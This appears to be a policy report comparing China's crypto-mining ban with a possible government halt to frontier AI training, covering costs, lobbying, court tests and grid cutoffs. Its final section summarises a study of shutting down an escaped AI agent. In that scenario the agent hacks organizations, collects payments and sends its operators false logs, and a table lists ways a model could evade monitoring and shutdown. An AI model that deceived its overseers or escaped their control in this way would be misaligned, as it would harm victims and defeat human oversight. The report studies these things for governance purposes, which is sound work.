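| Older mining machines, hashprice $25.93 | $1,130 | none (saves $0.07 million) | none (saves $2 million) |
| Recent mining machines, hashprice $19.04 | $1,410 | $0.21 million | $6 million |
| Recent mining machines, hashprice $25.93 | $1,920 | $0.72 million | $22 million |
| AI computing, at break-even | $25,700 | $24.5 million | $740 million |

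In each row, the loss is the missing revenue minus the owner's savings on electricity. The AI figure depends most on how long the chips stay useful. An idle day costs about $28 million if they last four years and about $20 million if they last seven. Neither figure includes profit, the work lost when a training run stops, or what a developer loses by falling behind a competitor.

Actual rents are probably higher than break-even. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once SpaceX delivers everything in their two agreements. At the break-even rate, that sum would rent four gigawatts, more than four times what Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in November.

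The table also shows why raising electricity prices works so well against miners. Electricity costs a mine with recent machines over 60% of its revenue, but costs an AI site only about 5% of what it needs to earn. If a government doubled the price from five cents to ten, the mine would lose money every day it ran, while the AI site would need only 5% more revenue. Inner Mongolia ended its preferential rates for miners in 2020, but the same measure would have little effect on an AI developer.

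Still, a rich government could afford to compensate the owners for a short AI shutdown. If ten one-gigawatt sites stood idle for a month, the owners would lose about $7.4 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, five companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, so the loss would be under 1% of that. But a permanent closure could destroy most of the $41 billion invested in each site, unless the owner could use the chips elsewhere.

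### Being paid to stop

Some miners switch off willingly when electricity is worth more than the bitcoin it would mine. Dividing a day's revenue per megawatt by 24 gives the power price above which it pays to stop. This is about $80 per megawatt-hour for the recent machines at $25.93, and about $1,070 for the AI site. Wholesale prices in Texas pass $80 fairly often on hot afternoons, but they reach $1,070 only when the grid is very short of power.

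Texas miners make money from being able to switch off. A miner with a fixed-price contract can stop mining and sell the power back at the market price. The grid operator also pays large customers to stand by, ready to cut their use at short notice. Riot Platforms, which runs a large mine at Rockdale, reported $31.7 million in credits for August 2023, a month of extreme heat. About $24 million came from power it didn't use, and most of the rest from standing by. Riot mined 333 bitcoins that month, worth roughly $9 million, so it earned over three times as much from its power arrangements as from mining.

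Transmission charges give miners another reason to stop. Texas bases a large customer's charges on how much power it draws at the grid's peak in each of four summer months, so a mine that shuts down at those times pays far less. Bitcoin's mining difficulty, which falls when the global network slows, dropped by a net 5.7% in July 2026. Harper and colleagues attribute the drop to Texas miners avoiding these peaks.

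Miners also stop without any payment when prices make mining unprofitable. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* reported that miners were scaling back their machines because total costs exceeded revenue at most of the publicly traded companies. By July 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), the network's hashrate was about 12% below its late-2025 peak. Governments that close mines are therefore forcing miners to do what they already do for commercial reasons, except that the owner can't switch the machines back on when the price recovers.

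AI sites can reduce their load too, at least for a few hours. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility to cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The software slowed or paused jobs whose users could tolerate a delay, and left urgent ones alone. The jobs still met the performance limits the team had set beforehand. That year, Google also agreed with two American utilities to reduce some of its machine-learning work when their grids were under strain.

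The Phoenix trial weakens the common claim that AI computing has to run at full power around the clock. It is good evidence that operators can schedule AI work around a grid emergency. But the cluster was tiny compared with a frontier site, and three-quarters of its load stayed on. A government can learn much less from the trial about the cost of a complete shutdown lasting weeks, when operators can't just delay jobs by a few hours.

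### Why miners are becoming landlords

The owners of many large mines have had to make the same comparison, since their grid connections can serve either industry. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, estimates that 11 publicly traded miners have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, enough to run 10% to 16% of the Bitcoin network. Mining chips cannot run AI, so these companies can offer only their buildings, their cooling and, above all, their grid connections, which now take three to five years to get. Hut 8 leased out a campus in Louisiana for $7 billion over 15 years. Other miners, such as IREN, bought GPUs and began selling cloud computing themselves.

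In the simplest deals, the tenant brings its own chips and pays for the electricity, and the miner collects rent. Large tenants commonly pay $100 to $150 per kilowatt per month, or $3,300 to $5,000 per megawatt per day. A miner with recent machines clears about $720 per megawatt per day from Bitcoin after paying for power, and still has to cover the cost of the machines. So a miner can earn five to seven times as much by renting an empty building to an AI company as by mining Bitcoin in it.

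The gap was narrower when miners signed some of these deals. CoinLab puts the hashprice at $49 in June 2024, and at that price the same machines would have cleared about $2,400. The deals also come mostly from listed American companies with good sites and access to capital, and Wu expects the economics to be very different elsewhere. A mine in a remote part of Kazakhstan might never find an AI tenant. But investors seem to agree with the companies that switched. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* reports that a group of mining stocks gained 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell 17%.

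When a site converts, the grid operator also loses a customer that could switch off on request. Wu notes that AI tenants want firm power, so the owner has to renegotiate the connection.

### Who else would lose money

Few people outside China's mining industry had money in the mines that closed in 2021. AI data centers have many more investors, partly because the companies building them have started to run out of their own cash. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five big companies' investment in 2026 to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. In the March draft of the same paper, he cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion these companies need for computing between 2025 and 2028. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, would supply about $800 billion of that.

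Meta, for example, sold 80% of its roughly $30 billion Hyperion project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion. At 6.58%, the interest comes to almost $5 million a day, whether or not any chips are running. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time, starting in 2029, and can leave at the end of each term. If it does, the owners put the site up for sale, and Meta has to cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. A long halt to AI training would leave Meta with less use for the site, but it would probably also push down the price of every such site at once, so Meta would owe more if it left.

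The developers' own promises support much of this borrowing. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies rely on those leases to finance the sites. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's total plans go well beyond that. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had $99.4 billion of orders in March 2026 and planned to fill nearly all of them from leased buildings (measuredai, 2026, *Neoclouds*). Nvidia is also exposed, because it guarantees some GPU rental firms a minimum income from their chips (SemiAnalysis, 2026, *how to price a gpu loan*).

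Who would pay for a shutdown depends on the contracts. If the leases stay in force, the developer pays for chips it can't use. If the developer can leave or goes bankrupt, the loss passes to the site's owner and then to the lenders. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for instance, allow either side to give 90 days' notice from early 2027, so a stop of more than a few months could leave SpaceX without the rent. All these parties would have reason to lobby against a shutdown.

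The data center boom has added less to American GDP than the amount spent on it. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one in which the boom never happened. Spending on data centers and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, and roughly half of that is above the earlier trend. But Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which don't add to American GDP. He estimates that the build-out has raised GDP by 0.3%, or by 0.6% when the stock market boom that came with it is included.

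If the build-out ended and the stock gains vanished, the model predicts about half a percentage point less growth in the next year and a quarter of a point less in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", though he stresses that it comes from a single model. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* warns that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh, who teaches at the school, points out that AI investment accounted for essentially all US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a count of investment alone includes imported chips, which Furman subtracts, and in his model, interest rates fall and other industries expand when AI spending drops.

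Furman's estimate covers the lost spending and the lost stock gains but leaves out whatever AI adds to productivity. That omission matters little for now, because *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far. The omission would matter more if businesses came to depend on AI and a government then shut down inference along with training.

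A halt could hurt the stock market most quickly. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Their shares are also sensitive to bad news. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% in a day, though no government had closed anything. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. If the possibility of slower construction helped cause that fall, an order to stop frontier training would probably cause a larger one, even if it left every building open.

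### What a stop to training would leave running

The $24.5 million a day is the cost of switching off the whole site. A government could instead stop only the training and let the owner keep earning by using the same chips for inference. The stop would then cost the difference between what the chips earn in training and what they earn answering users' questions, plus any income lost while they are idle before new work arrives.

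Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center in Tennessee, suggests that good chips don't stay idle for long. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its other data centers because of delays in the connection and mismatched chips. It rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. But developers were desperate for computing at the time, and this was only one site. If every developer stopped training in the same week, a large share of the world's AI chips would become available for inference at once, and the price of using them would fall.

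Some training sites would also be poorly placed to serve customers. Training doesn't require fast responses, so developers can build far from cities, wherever power is cheap. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that inference often has to be closer to its users. Distance matters more for a voice assistant than for an agent that works on a programming task for several hours, so a remote site would lose only some of its possible customers.

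In a halt of a few months, then, a developer with plenty of customers might lose little revenue, and would save the money it had meant to spend on training. The bigger loss would be in investors' expectations, because they are paying for data centers that will open in 2028 and 2029 on the assumption that better models will attract enough customers to fill them. Today's models could keep existing sites busy through a short halt, but it is much less clear that they could fill the new ones if the halt lasted for years.

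## Whether the firms would obey, resist or be protected

With so much money at stake, frontier AI companies would lobby against a halt and try to get it lifted if it came. China's cryptocurrency miners had little chance of doing either, because they earned a currency that Beijing distrusted and no ministry depended on them. The industry's closest equivalent to national champions was the makers of mining machines, and the ban did not restrict their business.

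AI developers have more powerful allies than cryptocurrency miners had. Armed forces use their models, politicians expect economic growth from them, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will get ahead. A halt therefore seems likely to meet much stiffer resistance than the mining ban did. There is good evidence that this resistance would include lobbying and lawsuits, but weaker evidence that large companies would defy a binding order, because several have obeyed such orders very quickly.

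### What the industry spends on politics

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 US elections. It supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

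This method of political spending came from the cryptocurrency industry. Andreessen Horowitz had also been a main donor to Fairshake, a fund that raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections, mostly from crypto companies and their investors. Fairshake and its allies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, who lost his seat.

The AI industry's political money doesn't all go to one side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Federal disclosures show that in 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on direct lobbying, Anthropic spent $720,000, and OpenAI spent $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023.

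These sums are large by political standards but small for the industry. The owner of a single one-gigawatt AI site would lose $100 million in about four idle days, so developers facing a real halt could afford to spend many times more. But the campaigns so far have been about ordinary regulation, and nobody knows how well the same money would work on politicians who believed the next training run was dangerous.

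*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, including the influence of AI companies. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt. He argues that the people who lead AI companies tend to be those who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from building it. They could also use their own models to sway the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

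Even so, Barnett rates company influence as reversible. He thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are his judgment, but the ordering makes sense because a new government can stop listening to a company much faster than it can end an economy's reliance on a tool that people use every day.

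### When the government takes the developer's side

The US government went beyond listening when it asked a judge, unsuccessfully, to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The company powers its Colossus 2 data center partly with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, reports that there are 69, mounted on trailers. The state's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile", and later let some of them run for five months beyond the usual twelve.

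In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that private citizens can help enforce. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines powering xAI's data center until the company went through the state's permit process. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Coleman (2026) describes this as a new and aggressive strategy for shielding data centers' electricity from citizen lawsuits.

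The judge had still not ruled by 1 September, so government lawyers filed another motion. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* that the lawyers accused the NAACP of "seeking to shut down a power facility needed for artificial-intelligence innovation" that supports military operations. They wanted a decision by 10 September or a pause in the case while they appealed.

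The military argument was about training as well as use. ESG Dive reported that a Defense Department official testified that xAI trains and upgrades its Grok models on Colossus 2, including versions the military uses. He called Grok one of only four proprietary frontier systems that can currently support national security work. Latitude Media reported the government's claim that any delay in developing and training Grok would directly threaten national security. These officials were arguing that the armed forces need future models as well as the ones they already have, so a halt that let the military keep its existing models would not meet their objection.

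The protection was incomplete. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it, holding that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. Her order left open whether xAI had broken the law. An appeals court had also refused to put the case on hold (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). By 1 November the court had also rejected xAI's request for dismissal (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

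The Justice Department was defending xAI against a private plaintiff. Such protection would matter a great deal if a state, a city or a citizens' group tried to stop a training run, but much less if the federal government wanted to stop it, because the government would no longer be protecting the developer. Its position can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, the administration forced another developer to take its best models offline, and three days later the Justice Department filed its first motion for xAI. The administration cited national security in both cases.

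### Anthropic and the June order

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration.

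Officials spent hours the next morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A government caller then gave the company 90 minutes from 1 p.m. to take both versions down, according to a source there, but Anthropic left them running.

The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either version, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

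Anthropic complied but openly disagreed. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

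The dispute ended in a bargain. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", according to its letter, quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, 18 days after imposing them, and public access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

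Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds some more demanding promises to give officials early access to the company's most advanced models, assign staff to work with them, and set aside computing capacity for government tests. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic had good reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would not like the risk that the government could turn off its models at any time. But Anthropic had also been willing to resist the government. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon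 had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" in return. On that Friday in June, it held out for most of the day while officials were only asking, and gave way when it received an order with legal force.

### Why an order about access is not an order to stop training

The June order restricted who could use two finished versions of one model. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could switch to them and keep paying. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it had to stop a training run, idle any chips or give up the weights, and it trained the new filter during the ban.

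Stopping a training run would be technically about as easy as removing Fable, since an engineer can save a checkpoint and end the job. Confirming that the run has stopped is harder. Millions of people could check for themselves that Fable was gone. If Anthropic had promised to stop training, its customers would have noticed no difference, and officials could not have confirmed from outside that it had stopped.

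The legal basis for cutting off Fable doesn't clearly extend to training either. Export controls restrict what foreigners can get from an American company. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A similar order would not obviously prevent American employees from training a model in the United States, although it could slow them down by excluding foreign colleagues. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs.

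A company can put up with an 18-day ban more easily than an indefinite one. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A developer that faced years without a new model would have more reason to sue instead of waiting.

However, some developers might accept a halt more readily if it covered all of them and they trusted the government to enforce it evenly, because they would not fear losing customers to one another. The June order applied to a single company, while its competitors went on selling their models. An official told Axios that no other model was powerful enough to cause the same concern.

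### Powerful companies that obeyed in China

China's treatment of its own technology companies suggests that this kind of obedience isn't limited to one American firm. In November 2020, about six months before the national crackdown on mining, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app.

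These companies were among the most successful in China, with hundreds of millions of customers and rich foreign investors, but none of them openly fought the orders. Alibaba publicly accepted its fine and promised to comply. Size and fame did not protect the companies from a determined government, and they had no independent court to turn to.

Beijing wanted to control Ant, Alibaba and Didi rather than close them, and all three stayed in business. Its campaign against private tutoring came closer to shutting down an industry. In July 2021 the government barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to younger children. The result was similar to that of the mining ban: the big listed tutoring companies gave up that business by the end of the year, while many individual tutors kept teaching in secret.

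If the Chinese government wanted to stop its AI developers, it could therefore expect the large ones to obey. But it may never want to, since it now relies on the same companies in its competition with the United States. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited leading technology entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting in Beijing.

### Miners who won

Miners have political allies in some places. American officials considered following China's example. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes mining bans, reported in early 2023 that a White House report had suggested executive action or legislation to "limit or eliminate" energy-intensive mining. Senator Elizabeth Warren was investigating mining companies in Texas. But Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, and one of its senators, Ted Cruz, welcomed the industry, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming supported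 it in Congress.

Congress passed no such law, and in 2023 it ignored President Biden's proposal for a 30% tax on the electricity that miners use. The same year, Montana and Arkansas passed laws to stop local governments from singling out mines, although Arkansas gave some of that power back in 2024 after residents complained about the noise. New York did restrict mining in 2022, but it only suspended new permits for mines that run on fossil-fuel power plants, and only for two years. By June 2024 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, was telling voters that he wanted all the remaining bitcoin to be made in the United States.

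Miners also know how to use the courts. In February 2024, Riot Platforms and a Texas industry group sued the Energy Information Administration over a federal survey that would have counted American mines and asked miners only to fill in a form. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation. A federal judge suspended the survey within days, and the agency then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

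Cryptocurrency mining was easy to shut down in large part because the miners were in China. The United States, with its independent courts, competing parties and 50 state governments, would have found the same industry much harder to close. A prediction about an American halt to AI training that is based on the Chinese ban should therefore account for the difference between the countries as well as between the industries, and the difference between the countries may matter more.

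### A few known companies or thousands of hidden miners

Known companies are much easier to command than hidden miners. Malaysian authorities needed thousands of raids against illegal miners, while the US government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people with one letter. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so officials could deliver a halt order to all of them in an afternoon.

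A large company also has more to lose from cheating than an illegal miner does. Its executives are easy to identify and find. If it secretly continued a forbidden training run, it would have to mislead its investors, auditors and cloud provider, and hundreds of employees would know. Its business partners might report it too. In June the complaint against Anthropic came from Amazon, which had invested in the company and sold its models. A man with 25 mining machines in a rented shop has no shareholders. If the police find him, he loses the machines and perhaps his liberty, but thousands of other miners continue to operate.

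The same features give the large company better ways to resist openly. It can hire former officials, fund candidates, ask a judge to suspend the order, or offer enough concessions to get it withdrawn. It can also dispute what the order covers. If an order forbade training new frontier models, a developer's lawyers might argue that further training of last year's model was only maintenance, and most of the engineers best able to judge that claim would work for the developers.

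A dispersed industry tends to break a ban quietly for as long as it lasts, while companies in a concentrated industry are more likely to obey at once and then work to shorten it. China's mining ban is still law after more than five years, and hidden miners still break it. Compliance with the order against Fable was almost perfect, as far as outsiders could tell, but the order lasted less than three weeks. A lasting halt therefore depends less on companies' willingness to obey on the first day than on the government's ability to keep the order in force once they push back.

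### How a court test would work

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress sets in law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

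Under a test like that, officials in the June dispute would have had to take Amazon's report to a judge and explain why it pointed to an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would have answered that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the report's most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. The government would probably have lost on that evidence, and Fable would have stayed online during the case.

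The test would be even harder to meet for a training run, if a court applied it at all, because the dangerous model wouldn't exist yet. Officials could evaluate a checkpoint, but an ability that emerges late in training might not show up in it. The developer could argue that nothing catastrophic was imminent, because it still had to finish the model, test it and decide whether to release it. A judge might reasonably find the government's case premature.

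Barnett argues that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained, because they could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a finished model. He also expects no reliable warning before a point of no return. If he is right, a government that waited until it could prove imminent danger would usually have missed its best chance to act. But someone who thinks the danger is remote will see a requirement to prove imminent danger as sensible protection against officials who shut down a product without giving a reason.

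If an order takes effect at once, the chips stop while the developer challenges it in court, but if the government has to win in court first, they keep running during the case. The NAACP asked for an emergency order against xAI's turbines on 6 May 2026, and the judge was planning a hearing for October. A developer could finish a frontier training run in that time. Courts can act faster, as they did for the Texas miners, but those miners needed only to keep an agency from collecting a form. A judge would probably want more time before stopping a project worth billions of dollars because of what an unfinished model might do.

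## Cutting the electricity

If a developer ignored an order to stop training, a government could try to cut off its electricity. That worked well against cryptocurrency mines, but a large AI site is harder to turn off from outside because it may have batteries, diesel generators or even its own gas plant. In the United States, officials also have no clear legal authority to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing.

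### Why the mines went dark

A typical mine gets all its electricity from one supplier, usually the local utility. When the supplier cuts the power, the machines stop at once and stay off until the supplier restores it. So officials in Sichuan could write to electricity companies in June 2021 and expect results within two days. Kazakhstan used the same method in January 2022, when its grid operator, KEGOC, cut off mines during a winter power shortage.

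Miners could buy backup generators, but they would lose money running them. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a gigawatt of machines would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, which would cost $6.7 million at $4 a gallon. A gigawatt of recent mining machines earned only about $1.9 million a day in late November 2026. An AI site of the same size has to earn about $25.7 million a day to break even, so its owner would much rather pay for diesel than let the chips sit idle.

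Some mines have a source of power other than the grid. A few mining companies own gas-fired plants, and others burn waste gas at oil wells. In China, some miners bypassed the state grid and bought power directly from generating stations.

### What an AI site can run on

A large AI site normally takes its power from high-voltage lines through one or more substations. The site may also have up to three other power supplies behind that connection.

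| Supply | How much of the site it can carry | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Usually all of it | Until the utility disconnects it |
| Batteries or flywheels | The computers connected to them | Seconds to minutes |
| Diesel generators | Anything from essential equipment to the whole site | Commonly one to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | Part or all of it | As long as the pipeline supplies gas |

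The times for batteries and diesel are typical of the data center industry, and individual sites vary a good deal.

Batteries or flywheels keep the computers running between the loss of grid power and the start of the generators. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three common designs. In the first, a few large units of 2 to 5 MW each switch part of the building to a bank of batteries. In the second, every rack of computers has its own battery unit of 3 to 4 kW. The third uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps turning a generator while a diesel engine starts. All three respond the same way whether a line has failed or a utility has cut the power on purpose.

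AI chips overheat quickly without cooling, so an operator who wants to keep training through an outage must have enough generators to run the pumps and fans as well as the computers.

Some AI sites have much less backup power than an ordinary data center. In November 2025 Microsoft said that its new Atlanta site had no on-site generation or battery systems for its GPUs, because the local grid was reliable enough and leaving them out saved money. If a utility disconnected a site like that, its AI chips would stop about as quickly as the machines in a cryptocurrency mine. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, so a developer has less reason to pay for generators that can power every chip than a bank, whose computers can't go down for an hour. Officials could use permits to find out which sites have such generators.

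A gas plant is a bigger obstacle for a government than diesel generators are, because it can run for months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already gets power from the turbines in Southaven that the NAACP is trying to stop. NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* reports that a proposed plant for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene would emit more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If a gas plant emits about half a ton per megawatt-hour, that is roughly 1,800 MW running all year. The real output would probably be lower, because emissions forecasts often assume that a plant never stops. Even so, a plant of that size could power the whole site as it stood in November 2026, with a lot to spare.

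Developers turn to on-site gas mainly because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. In early 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned American data centers that would have their own power plants. Together they would need 56 GW, or about 30% of all the data center capacity then planned in the country. Developers will never build some of these sites, and they want to connect many of the others to the grid as soon as they can. Even so, a large share of new AI sites may be able to run without the grid, and a government could not shut those down by having utilities cut off their electricity.

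### Data centers that left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and several grid disturbances since 2024 have shown how they respond. The first began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a transmission line from lightning broke. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line, causing six short voltage drops within 82 seconds. According to NERC, about 1,500 MW of data centers switched to backup power.

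The data centers' own control systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of them. Many data centers count voltage disturbances and switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third voltage drop and did not return to the grid for hours.

A similar failure in February 2025 sent roughly 40 data centers onto backup power at the same moment, according to Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*. They had been using as much electricity as more than a million homes. The regional grid operator, PJM, puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer putting it at 1,800 MW.

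The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled free of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because loose bolts had made the joint overheat. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup, more than twice as much as in 2024. The demand left the grid in two waves about a minute apart. The first wave removed so much demand that the voltage on the remaining lines rose, which caused more data centers to disconnect. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

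None of these outages lasted long enough to test the sites' fuel reserves. A substation fire in Loudoun County in 2025 was a better test. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environmental regulator as saying that the data centers the substation served ran on backup power for several days in late June and early July. This outage was also the closest to a deliberate cutoff, because the sites had lost their supply and could not choose to reconnect.

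The Virginia events are strong evidence that data centers can keep working when they lose grid power, but weaker evidence that frontier AI training can. Northern Virginia's data centers mostly run websites, company software and cloud services, which customers expect never to fail. These data centers are also small compared with the newest AI campuses. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) found that the load lost in July 2024 was spread across about 60 connection points, the largest of which lost only 85 MW. Nobody has reported a one-gigawatt AI campus running through a long outage on its generators.

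The events settle one practical worry, that the shock of cutting off large AI sites might bring down the grid. In July 2026 PJM lost almost 4% of its total demand in about a minute, the equivalent of more than three one-gigawatt campuses. It brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. If officials gave notice, the operator could reduce the load gradually and avoid most of the shock.

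### A ladder of responses

The most detailed study of cutting power to an AI system is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It examines what American authorities could do if they had to cut the electricity to stop a model that had escaped its operators' control. It concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

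The main example is a moderately dangerous AI agent. A medium-sized company adapts a frontier model for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts collecting payments that it describes as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so nobody there notices. The original developer licensed out the model and cannot turn this copy off.

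Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a case of this size because officials would probably try to follow the law in a smaller emergency, whereas they might ignore the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened.

The study sorts the possible responses into six levels, from the most precise to the bluntest. The last column below applies the same levels to a case the study does not consider, in which a developer refuses to stop a training run.

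| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail against an escaped model | Against a developer that keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The model hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough | Officials know the site, but may not know what the chips are computing |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and canceled credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | The developer refuses, but a cloud provider could lock out its tenant |
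| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control | The developer refuses |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | A landlord may obey; a developer that owns the site may not |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center landlords | One missed connection is enough | A run inside one site needs little outside traffic |
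| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves abroad | Backup power or an on-site plant keeps the site running |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. It stops everything in the building, including the work of tenants who have done nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop" and say that if the companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is the courts.

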